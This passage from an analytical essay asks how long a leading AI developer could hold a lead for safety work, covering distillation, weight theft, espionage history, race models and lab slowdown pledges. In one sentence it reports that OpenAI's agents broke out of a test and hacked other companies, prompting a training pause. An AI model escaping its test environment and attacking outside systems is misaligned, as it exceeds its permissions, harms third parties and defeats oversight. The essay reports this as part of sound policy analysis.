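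China's Ministry of Commerce rejects the accusations in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), saying that there is no evidence for them and that many American companies have distilled Chinese models. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. That differs from the conduct alleged in the accusations, because the Chinese developers published those models for anyone to use.

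American and Chinese officials disagree less about distillation itself than about how companies have used it. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard method and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, according to the Reuters investigation in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that the White House also supports "legitimate" distillation and objects only to large-scale covert use. Distillation is not illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models to build competitors. A Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) that neither country's law defines distillation clearly enough to support a lawsuit.

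Distillation saves the rival the same number of months whether or not it counts as stealing, so the classification doesn't affect Magma's timetable. But there are fewer examples of "industrial espionage" if the term means breaking into a company and taking its secrets.

The best-documented case is that of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. The Justice Department indicted him in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A jury convicted him in January 2026. The files described the chips and software in Google's AI data centres, not model weights. In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from staff discussions, but did not reach the systems that held its models.

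Weights have leaked too. Copies of Meta's first LLaMA model were circulating publicly about a week after Meta shared it with approved researchers in February 2023. LLaMA was not a frontier model, and Meta had already given the weights to many outsiders, so the leak is weak evidence of how hard it would be to steal Magma's best system.

Public disputes between American companies are mostly about staff. xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that OpenAI had hired its employees to obtain its secrets. OpenAI denied it. In February 2026 a judge dismissed the first version of the complaint because it did not show misconduct by OpenAI itself, but allowed xAI to amend it. The AI Futures Project writes that OpenAI and Anthropic are constantly stealing each other's advances, but it counts reading papers, talking to a rival's model and hiring a rival's researchers as stealing. An American company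 caught stealing weights could face prosecution and lose customers and staff, for a gain of perhaps two months. The second step of the argument is therefore much stronger for Chinese followers than for the leader's closest American rival.

### How many months does distillation save?

The same Reuters investigation reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and government documents, and found that distillation had moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In one early project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and built 10,750 training examples to improve an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to Chinese teams because they can pay for one expensive answer from an American model and then reuse it many times.

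People who know the industry disagree about how much distillation helps. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The advisory doesn't settle this, because the number of tokens a company took doesn't show how much they improved its models.

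The amounts were at least large enough to matter. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 into a smaller model, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. Distilled copies are good, but not as good as the original. A 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen, trained on R1's answers, scored 94% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 97% for R1, and 62% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 72%. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 84% and 34%.

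How many months such gains are worth depends on how fast the field moves. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) estimate in the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that the computing power used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year. Better methods make each unit of computing power go about three times as far each year, for a combined 15-fold annual gain. At that rate, a threefold saving in computing power is worth about five months and a fivefold saving about seven. Since Epoch AI guesses that distillation saves several-fold, five to seven months is a reasonable first estimate.

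This conversion depends heavily on the growth rate. If progress came from chips alone and each developer's supply only tripled each year, the same savings would be worth more than twice as many months. The lower figures seem more realistic as long as everyone's methods keep improving.

They may still be too high, because distillation helps mainly at one stage of training. In *How distillation is used today*, the researcher Nathan Lambert explains that developers use a stronger model's answers to give their own model a start in a new kind of task. The model then needs a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which it improves by trial and error. As developers have scaled up that later stage, distillation has contributed less to the final performance. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, makes the same point from experience at the AI company Zyphra, which also distils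 other models. Beren adds that Chinese developers could pay experts in China to write the data instead, but prefer distillation because it is much cheaper.

The US advisory claims that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, according to Caixin. But Moonshot announced K3 little more than five weeks after Anthropic launched Fable 5, so Lambert thinks training on Fable 5's outputs probably had no impact on K3. Moonshot may have taken the data but had little time to use it, and older Claude models could have contributed more.

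America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* points out that the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind American ones since early 2025. The institute takes this as evidence that Chinese developers distil each new American model and release their own a few months later. Without distillation, it thinks, the American lead might be far larger than seven months. Epoch AI's explanation for the steady lag is that the overall gap in computing power probably hasn't changed much either, and both explanations could be true.

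If distillation saves five to seven months, Chinese developers, who are about six months behind today, would be roughly a year behind without it. The gap would probably be somewhat smaller than that, because they would find substitutes.

A rival also can't distil a model it can't use, which matters a great deal in the nearcast. If Magma finishes a transformative system and keeps it inside the company while testing it, the rival can learn only from Magma's older products unless it steals something.

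### Stolen weights, stolen methods and hired staff

Model weights are the most valuable thing to steal if the thief wants a working system immediately. In 2024 RAND called them an AI developer's "crown jewels" because they contain the results of its spending on data, algorithms and computing power. A thief with the weights can run and adapt the model without further research.

The theft would be especially dangerous during a safety delay, because the thief would get a system that Magma is holding back until it can trust it. If the thief deployed this untested copy, Karnofsky's window would close.

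Weights are much less useful for building the next model. They don't include the training data, the code, the failed experiments or the chips. A thief can infer some of the methods from them but has to recreate the rest. Suppose a rival steals a model from Magma in January and then improves it half as fast as Magma does, because it has less computing power. By July the rival is three months behind again. That regained lead would help Magma little if the stolen model were already transformative.

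A stolen research method, by contrast, gives the thief no model to deploy but can improve the models it trains later. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the thumbs-up method that Magma uses. A thief who had obtained it before publication could have improved every language model it trained afterwards. Only a thief with the computing power, data and engineers to use the method would benefit, and even then it would need perhaps three months for a new training run.

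Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't estimate how many months such a theft would save, but their growth rates allow a rough calculation. Methods account for about 40% of a year's progress and computing power for the rest, so a rival a year behind in both would save about five months by stealing all of the past year's methods. A rival can also gain this kind of knowledge legally by hiring researchers, though each knows only part of it.

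The table applies these estimates to a rival that would be 12 months behind without any copying.

| What the rival obtains | Months saved | Lag left |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the finished system | 12 | 0 |
| All the leader's methods from the past year | about 5 | about 7 |
| A few of the leader's senior researchers | 0–5 | 7–12 |
| Answers from the leader's public models (distillation) | up to 5–7 | 5–7 or more |

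The savings overlap, so adding them would overstate the total. For example, a researcher who changes jobs may bring methods that the new employer has already stolen or worked out.

Only stealing the weights would erase the whole lead. A rival that stole just the methods would still be more than six months behind if it started at least ten months behind. But China is now about six months behind, even after its gains from distillation. By the same arithmetic, stealing all the methods behind that remaining gap would save China another two and a half months and leave it three and a half months behind. Almost any further leak would therefore take a six-month American lead over China below Karnofsky's minimum.

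### Could Magma keep a state out?

RAND's 2024 report identified 38 ways of attacking model weights and defined five levels of security. Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report, summarizes it in *Securing AI Model Weights*, which describes attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced state operations. A company at level one can keep out amateurs, while one at level five could probably resist a top-priority operation on which one of the world's most capable states might spend up to $1 billion over several years.

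Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, judged that OpenAI and Anthropic were at level two of this scale in December 2024 and that Google might be at level three. Anthropic adopted stronger protections in May 2025, but these were mainly meant to stop attackers other than the most capable states. Dean thought getting from level three to level five would take about a year, with a great deal of government help. Most of the security professionals he polled expected a state to steal a frontier American model before 2030.

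A company at level five could still lose its weights during a long delay. Dean defines each level as a 95% chance of defeating an attempt to steal the weights within two months. If a capable state made a new attempt every two months, and each had an independent 5% chance of success, the weights would stay safe with the following probabilities:

| Length of Magma's delay | Chance that nobody steals the weights |
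|---|---|
| 6 months | 86% |
| 12 months | 74% |
| 24 months | 54% |

The attempts would not really be independent. If Magma's defences had no weakness that the attacker could find, they might hold for the full two years, and Magma could also improve them in that time. But a company at level two or three would probably do much worse than the table suggests against the same attacker, and any company would find it hard to keep something this valuable secret for two years.

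Methods are harder to protect than weights. A company can keep weights on a small number of servers, but its researchers need to know the methods to do their jobs. In their 2026 report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on 20 experts and identified 44 ways methods could leak. The experts thought even attackers with few resources could easily exploit human weaknesses, such as careless conversation. Some of the most important ideas are also the easiest to pass on. For example, the attention mechanism behind modern language models is simple enough to explain in casual conversation.

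Dean estimated that about 1,000 employees at the leading American company had broad access to its methods, and assumed that 0.5% to 1% of them might be leaking to China. The lower figure is roughly the share of spies among the most important staff of the Manhattan Project. If the company restricted access to 200 people and the leak rate stayed the same, the chance of at least one leaker would still be between 63% and 87%. These rates are guesses, but they illustrate why restricting access helps less than one might expect.

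RAND's highest level of protection for methods would involve isolated buildings, government-style vetting, limits on travel and possibly living quarters on site. The experts mostly agreed that strict measures would be expensive and that strong security was needed against states, but they disagreed about whether the benefits were worth the lost productivity. A company two months ahead of its nearest American rival might lose first place by adopting such measures, so it has a strong reason to delay them.

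Once the most capable system is private, distillation is easier to defend against than espionage. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that distillation gets around security for weights because it doesn't require access to them. A rival that could no longer distil the system would have more reason to steal its weights. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that unreleased internal models are already the greater risk.

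### What spying achieved in earlier races

The first Soviet atomic bomb, tested in August 1949, copied an American design that the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed to Soviet intelligence. A committee of the US Congress estimated in 1951 that spying had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying. Soviet scientists tested a lighter and more powerful design of their own in September 1951.

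Bostrom puts the actual lag at 49 months. If spying saved the Soviet Union 18 months, the lag would otherwise have been 67 months, so spying cut it by about a quarter. If the Soviet Union would have needed until the end of 1952 to build a bomb without spying, the cut was a little under half. Even one of the most successful thefts in history left the United States with a four-year lead, because the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build the plants to process it.

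Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, studied a much broader campaign. East Germany's foreign intelligence service kept a database of the information its informants sent home. The two economists matched the reports from 1970 to 1989 to industries, and found that industries that received more information caught up faster with their West German counterparts. Without espionage, the average productivity gap at the end of the Cold War would have been several percentage points larger. Most of the benefit came from a small number of high-quality reports.

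East Germany was still far less productive than West Germany after two decades of spying on this scale. The study measures productivity across whole industries, so its results can't be converted into months of lead for one AI system. They do support the view that stolen information helps a follower but can't replace everything else it lacks.

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) are more sceptical that theft can erase a lead. They compare two attempts to match an advanced weapon. Before the First World War, Germany took only a few years to build battleships comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*. China had far more difficulty matching the American F-22 fighter, despite extensive cyber-espionage. Its J-20 entered service more than 11 years after the F-22, and the first aircraft used Russian engines. Gilli and Gilli argue that weapons have become so complex that plans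 are no longer enough, and that a country also needs experience, much of it unwritten, that is spread across many engineers and firms.

Two cases can't establish a general rule, and the J-20 need not be an exact copy of the F-22 to be useful. The argument also applies only partly to AI, because a thief who steals model weights can run them on chips it already owns, while a thief who steals the plans for a jet engine has to manufacture it. To build a better model, though, the thief still needs computing power and experienced researchers. The historical cases are therefore a better guide to stolen methods than to stolen weights. Soviet spying saved between a quarter and a half of the lag, which happens to be close to the 40% estimated above for methods.

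### Do followers need to be close before they steal?

Followers have stolen technology without waiting for a close race. Soviet intelligence was collecting British research on the bomb by 1941, before the Soviet Union had a serious bomb project. East Germany spied on industries in which it was hopelessly behind. Ding began copying Google's files in 2022, and Chinese models still trailed by up to 14 months in 2024.

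A follower that is further behind has more to gain from theft. Stealing Magma's weights would save it two months if Magma is two months ahead, and 18 months if Magma is 18 months ahead. The follower also has less to lose, since it can't win through its own research. A government that expects the leader's system to change the balance of power might take risks that no company would take for a small commercial advantage.

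But being further behind also makes stolen methods harder to use. Glitz and Meyersson found that espionage helped most in industries that were already closer to the West German frontier. A country with few chips and no experienced developers might be unable to use a training method it stole. The most dangerous thief is far enough behind to gain many months and capable enough to use what it takes. Chinese developers fit this description well, because they have excellent researchers and can already train models within months of the frontier. CNAS also notes that once one of them has absorbed an American model's abilities, others can distil from that developer's model.

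Relying on copying also keeps a follower behind. The Shanghai researchers who distilled o1 warned that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on breakthroughs by others. A rival that steals only finished systems can catch up, but it needs its own research to get ahead.

So competition between close rivals is a poor explanation for a window of less than six months. If they are that close, the window is already short unless they agree to wait, and espionage changes little. Theft matters more when the lead is long. By the rough estimates above, if a rival stole all of Magma's recent methods, an 18-month lead would shrink to about 11 months, still well inside Karnofsky's window. If the rival stole the weights of the finished system, the lead could fall from 18 months to almost nothing in a day, and Magma might not find out until the rival had deployed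 the system.

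## Would a long lead make developers cooperate?

Lifland and Siegmann suggest that companies might cooperate and so leave Magma more than two years, which could mean two things. A long lead might cause cooperation, because rivals with no hope of catching up have little reason to hurry. Or rivals might agree to wait even if they are close behind, which would also give Magma a long window. In the formula A = L + C − S, the first reading is that a large lag (L) makes rivals wait longer (C), and the second is that C can be large even when L is small.

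Whether cooperation needs a long lead matters because the two leading American developers are less than two months apart. If it does, they probably won't cooperate. Otherwise, they could agree on a delay that would be too risky for either to take alone.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model of how competition affects safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions lower a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

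Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's level of safety is

**s = Δ/e**

up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is the difference in capability between the leader and the runner-up.

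Suppose there are two teams, enmity is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the runner-up could win by choosing slightly less than 0.4, which would give it almost a 40% chance of success. Letting the leader win would be worth only 0.3 to the runner-up (a 60% chance of an outcome it values at 0.5), so it would cut its precautions and overtake. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.4, which carries a 60% risk of disaster. The leader then stays ahead, because the runner-up would have to go below 0.2 to win, and winning that way is worth no more to it than letting the leader win (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2).

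If the leader is ahead by 0.4 instead, it can choose a safety level of 0.8, and the risk falls to 20%.

| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Risk of disaster if enmity is 0.5 | Risk of disaster if enmity is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% |

A leader with a larger advantage takes more precautions without any agreement, but only because it can do so and still stay ahead. That is good news for Magma, though it isn't cooperation between developers.

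Halving the enmity between teams (e) allows the leader as much extra safety as doubling its advantage (Δ), so two teams that trust each other can be careful even if neither is far ahead. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by sharing technology, agreeing on common aims or merging. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model to developers who promise in advance to give away much of any extremely large profits.

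Mergers would also reduce the number of teams, which tends to widen the gap between the best two and leave the leader more room for safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a related result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who found that splitting an industry among more companies shifts its resources towards speed, even if its total resources stay the same.

The model doesn't measure leads in months, so it can't be used to estimate how much safety a six-month lead would add. Each team chooses once and can't respond to events. The model also assumes that all teams agree on how much risk remains at a given level of safety, which is one of the things real developers disagree about most.

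### Should rivals know how far apart they are?

The model's most surprising result is that information about capabilities makes a disaster more likely. Take two teams with an enmity of 1, whose capabilities can fall anywhere between 0 and 2 with equal probability. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these average risks:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
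| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

If two teams know nothing about either team's capability, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by only half that amount, because capabilities range so widely. The cut also makes a disaster more likely in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. At these values the cut is never worthwhile, so both teams choose complete safety. Once they can see that they are close in capability, each knows that a small cut could decide the race.

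But these averages don't show the effect on a team that is well ahead. In the same example, a team with a capability of 1 that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of 0.5. It would choose 0.8 if it could see that its rival was at 0.2, but only 0.2 if it saw a rival at 0.8. Knowing the rival's capability therefore makes the leader more cautious when its lead is long and less cautious when the race is close.

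Secrecy can make an agreement to slow down harder to keep, because a company that can't see what its rival is doing can't tell whether the rival has kept its promise. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), as summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, model two firms that choose how fast to advance while facing a shared risk of disaster. The firms can race for ever only if the risk is low, and hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder for them to sustain.

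OpenAI and Anthropic can tell from each other's public models that the race is close, which is when information does the most harm in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But they can't see each other's unreleased models, so neither could easily check that the other had slowed down.

### Followers that gamble and leaders that don't need a deal

In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, a runner-up that is far enough behind lets the leader win, but real people may not. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice was faster and could help them catch up, and those who had fallen behind chose it more often. Unsafe choices by one participant also encouraged unsafe choices by their opponent.

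The participants played a simplified game, without the staff, shareholders and regulators that real companies have. Still, if real followers behave the same way, a long lead would make them less willing to wait, and cutting corners would help them catch up. A developer with a nine-month lead over a follower that gambles could then have less than nine months before the follower catches up.

A long lead can also make the leader less cooperative. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that can either observe a moratorium on superintelligence or race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if they race. The paper argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium, but a frontrunner confident of winning might still prefer to race. Uncertainty about the technology favors a moratorium, because neither country can be sure of winning. On this account, the best time to negotiate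 is before anyone has a lead that looks decisive.

### Bargaining from in front

Anthropic takes nearly the opposite view of negotiations with China. In the paper where it claimed a 12-to-24-month American lead was possible, it wrote that the prospects for engagement on safety are "best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". It argues that if Chinese developers are level or close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models without proper tests, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

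Anthropic also argues that Chinese developers are currently less careful. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results. In CAISI's tests, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. If its closest foreign rivals aren't cautious enough to wait, Magma needs either a long lead over them or an agreement with them.

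The argument explains why a leader with a long lead would find it easier to be careful, but it is less clear why such a leader would make a deal. Suppose that developing TAI first is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser, and that racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. A deal would remove the risk and let the two sides divide the 100.

| Leader's chance of winning the race | Leader's expected value from racing | Follower's expected value from racing |
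|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| 70% | 59.5 | 25.5 |
| 90% | 76.5 | 8.5 |

Racing is worth 85 in total however long the lead is, and a deal is worth 100, so both sides would always prefer some division of the 100 to racing. But the leader would refuse an equal division once its chance of winning passed about 59%, so a deal made when the lead is long would have to favor the leader. The leader would want something like a joint pause that kept its lead intact. At odds of nine to one in the leader's favor, that pause would be worth 90 to the leader and 10 to the follower, and both would do better than if they raced.

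The follower might still refuse, because it would have to trust a much stronger party to keep its word later, when the follower would have even less power to respond. It might also underestimate the lead. A follower that put its own chance of winning at 40% would expect 34 from racing, while a leader that put the follower's chance at 10% would want at least 76.5 from a deal, so no split of the 100 available would satisfy both. A visible lead helps because both sides would then make similar estimates.

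In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the AI Futures Project, Marsh warns that some proposals look great at first but fail once you trace their effects through a scenario. A plan to extend a lead in order to bargain should be checked the same way, because a longer lead would get the leader better terms but also make the leader more tempted to do without a deal.

A leading company may be able to influence others without negotiating. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a "Race to the Top" in which companies copy one another's safety practices to attract staff and customers. Amodei thinks this works best for the company in the lead, though it works somewhat for others, and admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Copying a rival's safety practices is a form of cooperation, but it gives Magma no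 extra time unless those practices include waiting.

### What have OpenAI and Anthropic promised?

OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains the best-known promise to cooperate. In it, OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. OpenAI left the details to individual agreements, but said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

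The two years in the clause refer to how close the other project is to AGI, not to its lead over OpenAI, which could be a single month. So the clause is based on the assumption that developers will cooperate when AGI is near and the leader is careful, even if the lead is short.

That makes the clause hard to apply in a close race. If OpenAI and Anthropic both had a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, the clause wouldn't settle which of them should stop, and OpenAI would have to decide for itself whether Anthropic was careful enough. The Charter also commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge, which would give it a reason to delay the decision.

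OpenAI may no longer intend to keep the promise. In April 2026 it published new principles that leave the promise out, and Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer step aside. But the Charter's page still carried the original wording in June. OpenAI has neither clearly withdrawn the commitment nor repeated it, so a competitor would be unwise to rely on it.

If OpenAI did step aside for Anthropic, Anthropic's lead over its nearest competitor would grow from less than two months to a little over four, based on the September figures. To extend it further, Anthropic would need similar promises from Google, Moonshot and several others.

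In its current Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4, Anthropic promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. This is a promise to act carefully on its own. It fits the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader takes as much care as its advantage allows.

Anthropic justifies the condition by pointing to a collective-action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The reasoning is sensible, but the condition makes the promise weakest in close races, where the danger appears greatest in the model.

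The policy includes two other commitments that depend on competitors. If all of Anthropic's competitors have strong precautions, Anthropic promises to delay until its own are at least as good. If a rival adopts a much better safety measure that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but it doesn't promise to delay its models while it does so.

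### Calls for a slowdown in a close race

Events in 2026 partly tested whether developers need long leads before they will cooperate. On 28 July, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories, more than 1,300 according to the software developer Simon Willison, included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They describe "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", in a passage quoted in the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet.

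The letter appeared a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken out of a test and hacked into other companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause model training, Axios reported. In September, Pachocki wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

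The government had also imposed some delays. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because of officials' concerns. Companies had therefore accepted delays of weeks without a long lead, either after an alarming incident or because the government required them.

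Later in September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for a slowdown in three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Outside evaluators matter for any agreement between close rivals because they could check whether a company had really slowed down.

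Amodei thought that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Axios reported in December that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call to slow down. The heads of four competing developers therefore publicly favoured slowing down at a time when none of them had a long lead.

Publicly supporting cooperation doesn't commit a developer to it, however. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as telling companies to press ahead and police themselves. The accord may make the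 companies more careful, but it doesn't require any of them to wait.

Amodei's November plan is more specific. He proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and government power to block dangerous training or releases. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one. A government agency could extend the wait. Amodei still opposes a pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

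Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that it also delayed a training run. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) was almost speechless at how little this was. He had earlier compared Amodei's proposals to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. After the November essay, he changed the 50 to 85.

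A 14-day wait is roughly what one would expect from a company less than two months ahead of or behind its nearest rival. Anthropic can accept a two-week delay on its own, but it wants a law in place before it waits 60 to 90 days.

### Do the companies want to slow down?

Cooperation is possible only if the developers would prefer a slower race. Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, denied that they would in his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, so he doesn't regard the race as a coordination failure. He expected progress to slow only slightly even if everyone who shared his concerns left the industry, because enough of the remaining developers would want to win.

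In the bargaining example, the gain from a deal depends on how risky both sides think racing is, and a long lead would not change that. A deal is worth 15 more than racing if they think racing carries a 15% risk, but only 1 more if they think the risk is 1%, which may not be enough to justify the trouble of negotiating.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people who favour racing overestimate the benefits of winning and underestimate the dangers, and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. These people often treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. If the paper is right, a developer that understood its own interests and expected others to slow down might slow down too.

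Karnofsky's description fits the leading American companies less well than it did in 2025. Their leaders now say they want to slow down, and OpenAI paused training after its agents' attack. But his argument needs only one capable developer that would rather race, and statements from four companies don't show that everyone close behind agrees. He also thinks low risk requires government policy that makes everybody follow the same rules. Amodei proposed something similar a year later.

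Some people in government don't want such rules. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote in August that a regulator for AI would create long queues for approval. He called it "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers, and said it would "handicap the U.S. relative to China, which will not adopt the same constraints" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). In November he dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic would use regulation for its own benefit.

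Sacks's point about China has some force while the American lead is only about six months, but it has less if slower American progress gives Chinese developers fewer advances to copy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and that it has other ways to hold China back. A lead over China therefore helps American companies cooperate, even though none of them has a long lead over the others.

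Competition law is a more immediate obstacle. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press. They alleged that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors.

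Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work didn't have to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about a waiver in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Cooperation between developers carries the most legal risk when the race is close, which is also when cooperation is most useful. A company that is a year ahead can delay on its own, but two companies that are two months apart have to agree on a delay, and courts are suspicious when close competitors agree to hold back their products. A law that imposed the same wait on every company would avoid this problem, because the companies would not need an agreement.

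### Could cooperation create more than two years?

The waiting period would delay TAI by less than one might think, because research would continue with the best model that had already finished its wait, which would be only slightly weaker than the new one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effects with the AI Futures Project's model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

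| Measure | Lifland: full automation of AI research | Lifland: automation of nearly all white-collar work | Gould and Bostock: superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | about 2 months (for 60–90 days) | about 3.5–5 months (for 60–90 days) | 126 days |

The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, since they come from the same model. Lifland calls the uncertainty high and generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement from January 2027. He also estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay of a training run, during which other research continued, would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

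Such delays give everyone more time before TAI arrives, but Magma's window starts once it has a system it could deploy. Even if the whole wait counted towards C, Magma would have four to five months before an American rival two months behind it could deploy, which is less than Karnofsky's minimum of six.

For the lead to last more than two years, the American rival would have to wait at least 22 months after it had a comparable system. A Chinese developer six months behind would have to wait at least 18 months, assuming it stole nothing. Every other capable developer, including any that publishes its model weights, would have to make a similar promise. Nothing that companies or governments have proposed for 2027 comes close to this, apart from proposals for an international halt.

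Lifland, who helped raise the original question about Magma's lead, now argues for something on that scale. He thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, and that the American lead over China is "nowhere near that long". He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing. He wants a deal because the American lead is too short to provide the years of slowdown he thinks are needed.

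The US and Chinese governments have made only a small start on cooperation. In September, during a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline might make it easier to negotiate a slowdown later, but it doesn't commit either country to one.

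## Are leads between six months and two years really unlikely?

Lifland and Siegmann argue, in a single tentative sentence, that Magma's lead will probably be either more than two years or less than six months. They give no probability and don't explain why a lead of, say, 12 months would be hard to sustain. Such an explanation makes the argument more convincing, so it is worth constructing one before looking for faults.

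### How the middle could empty

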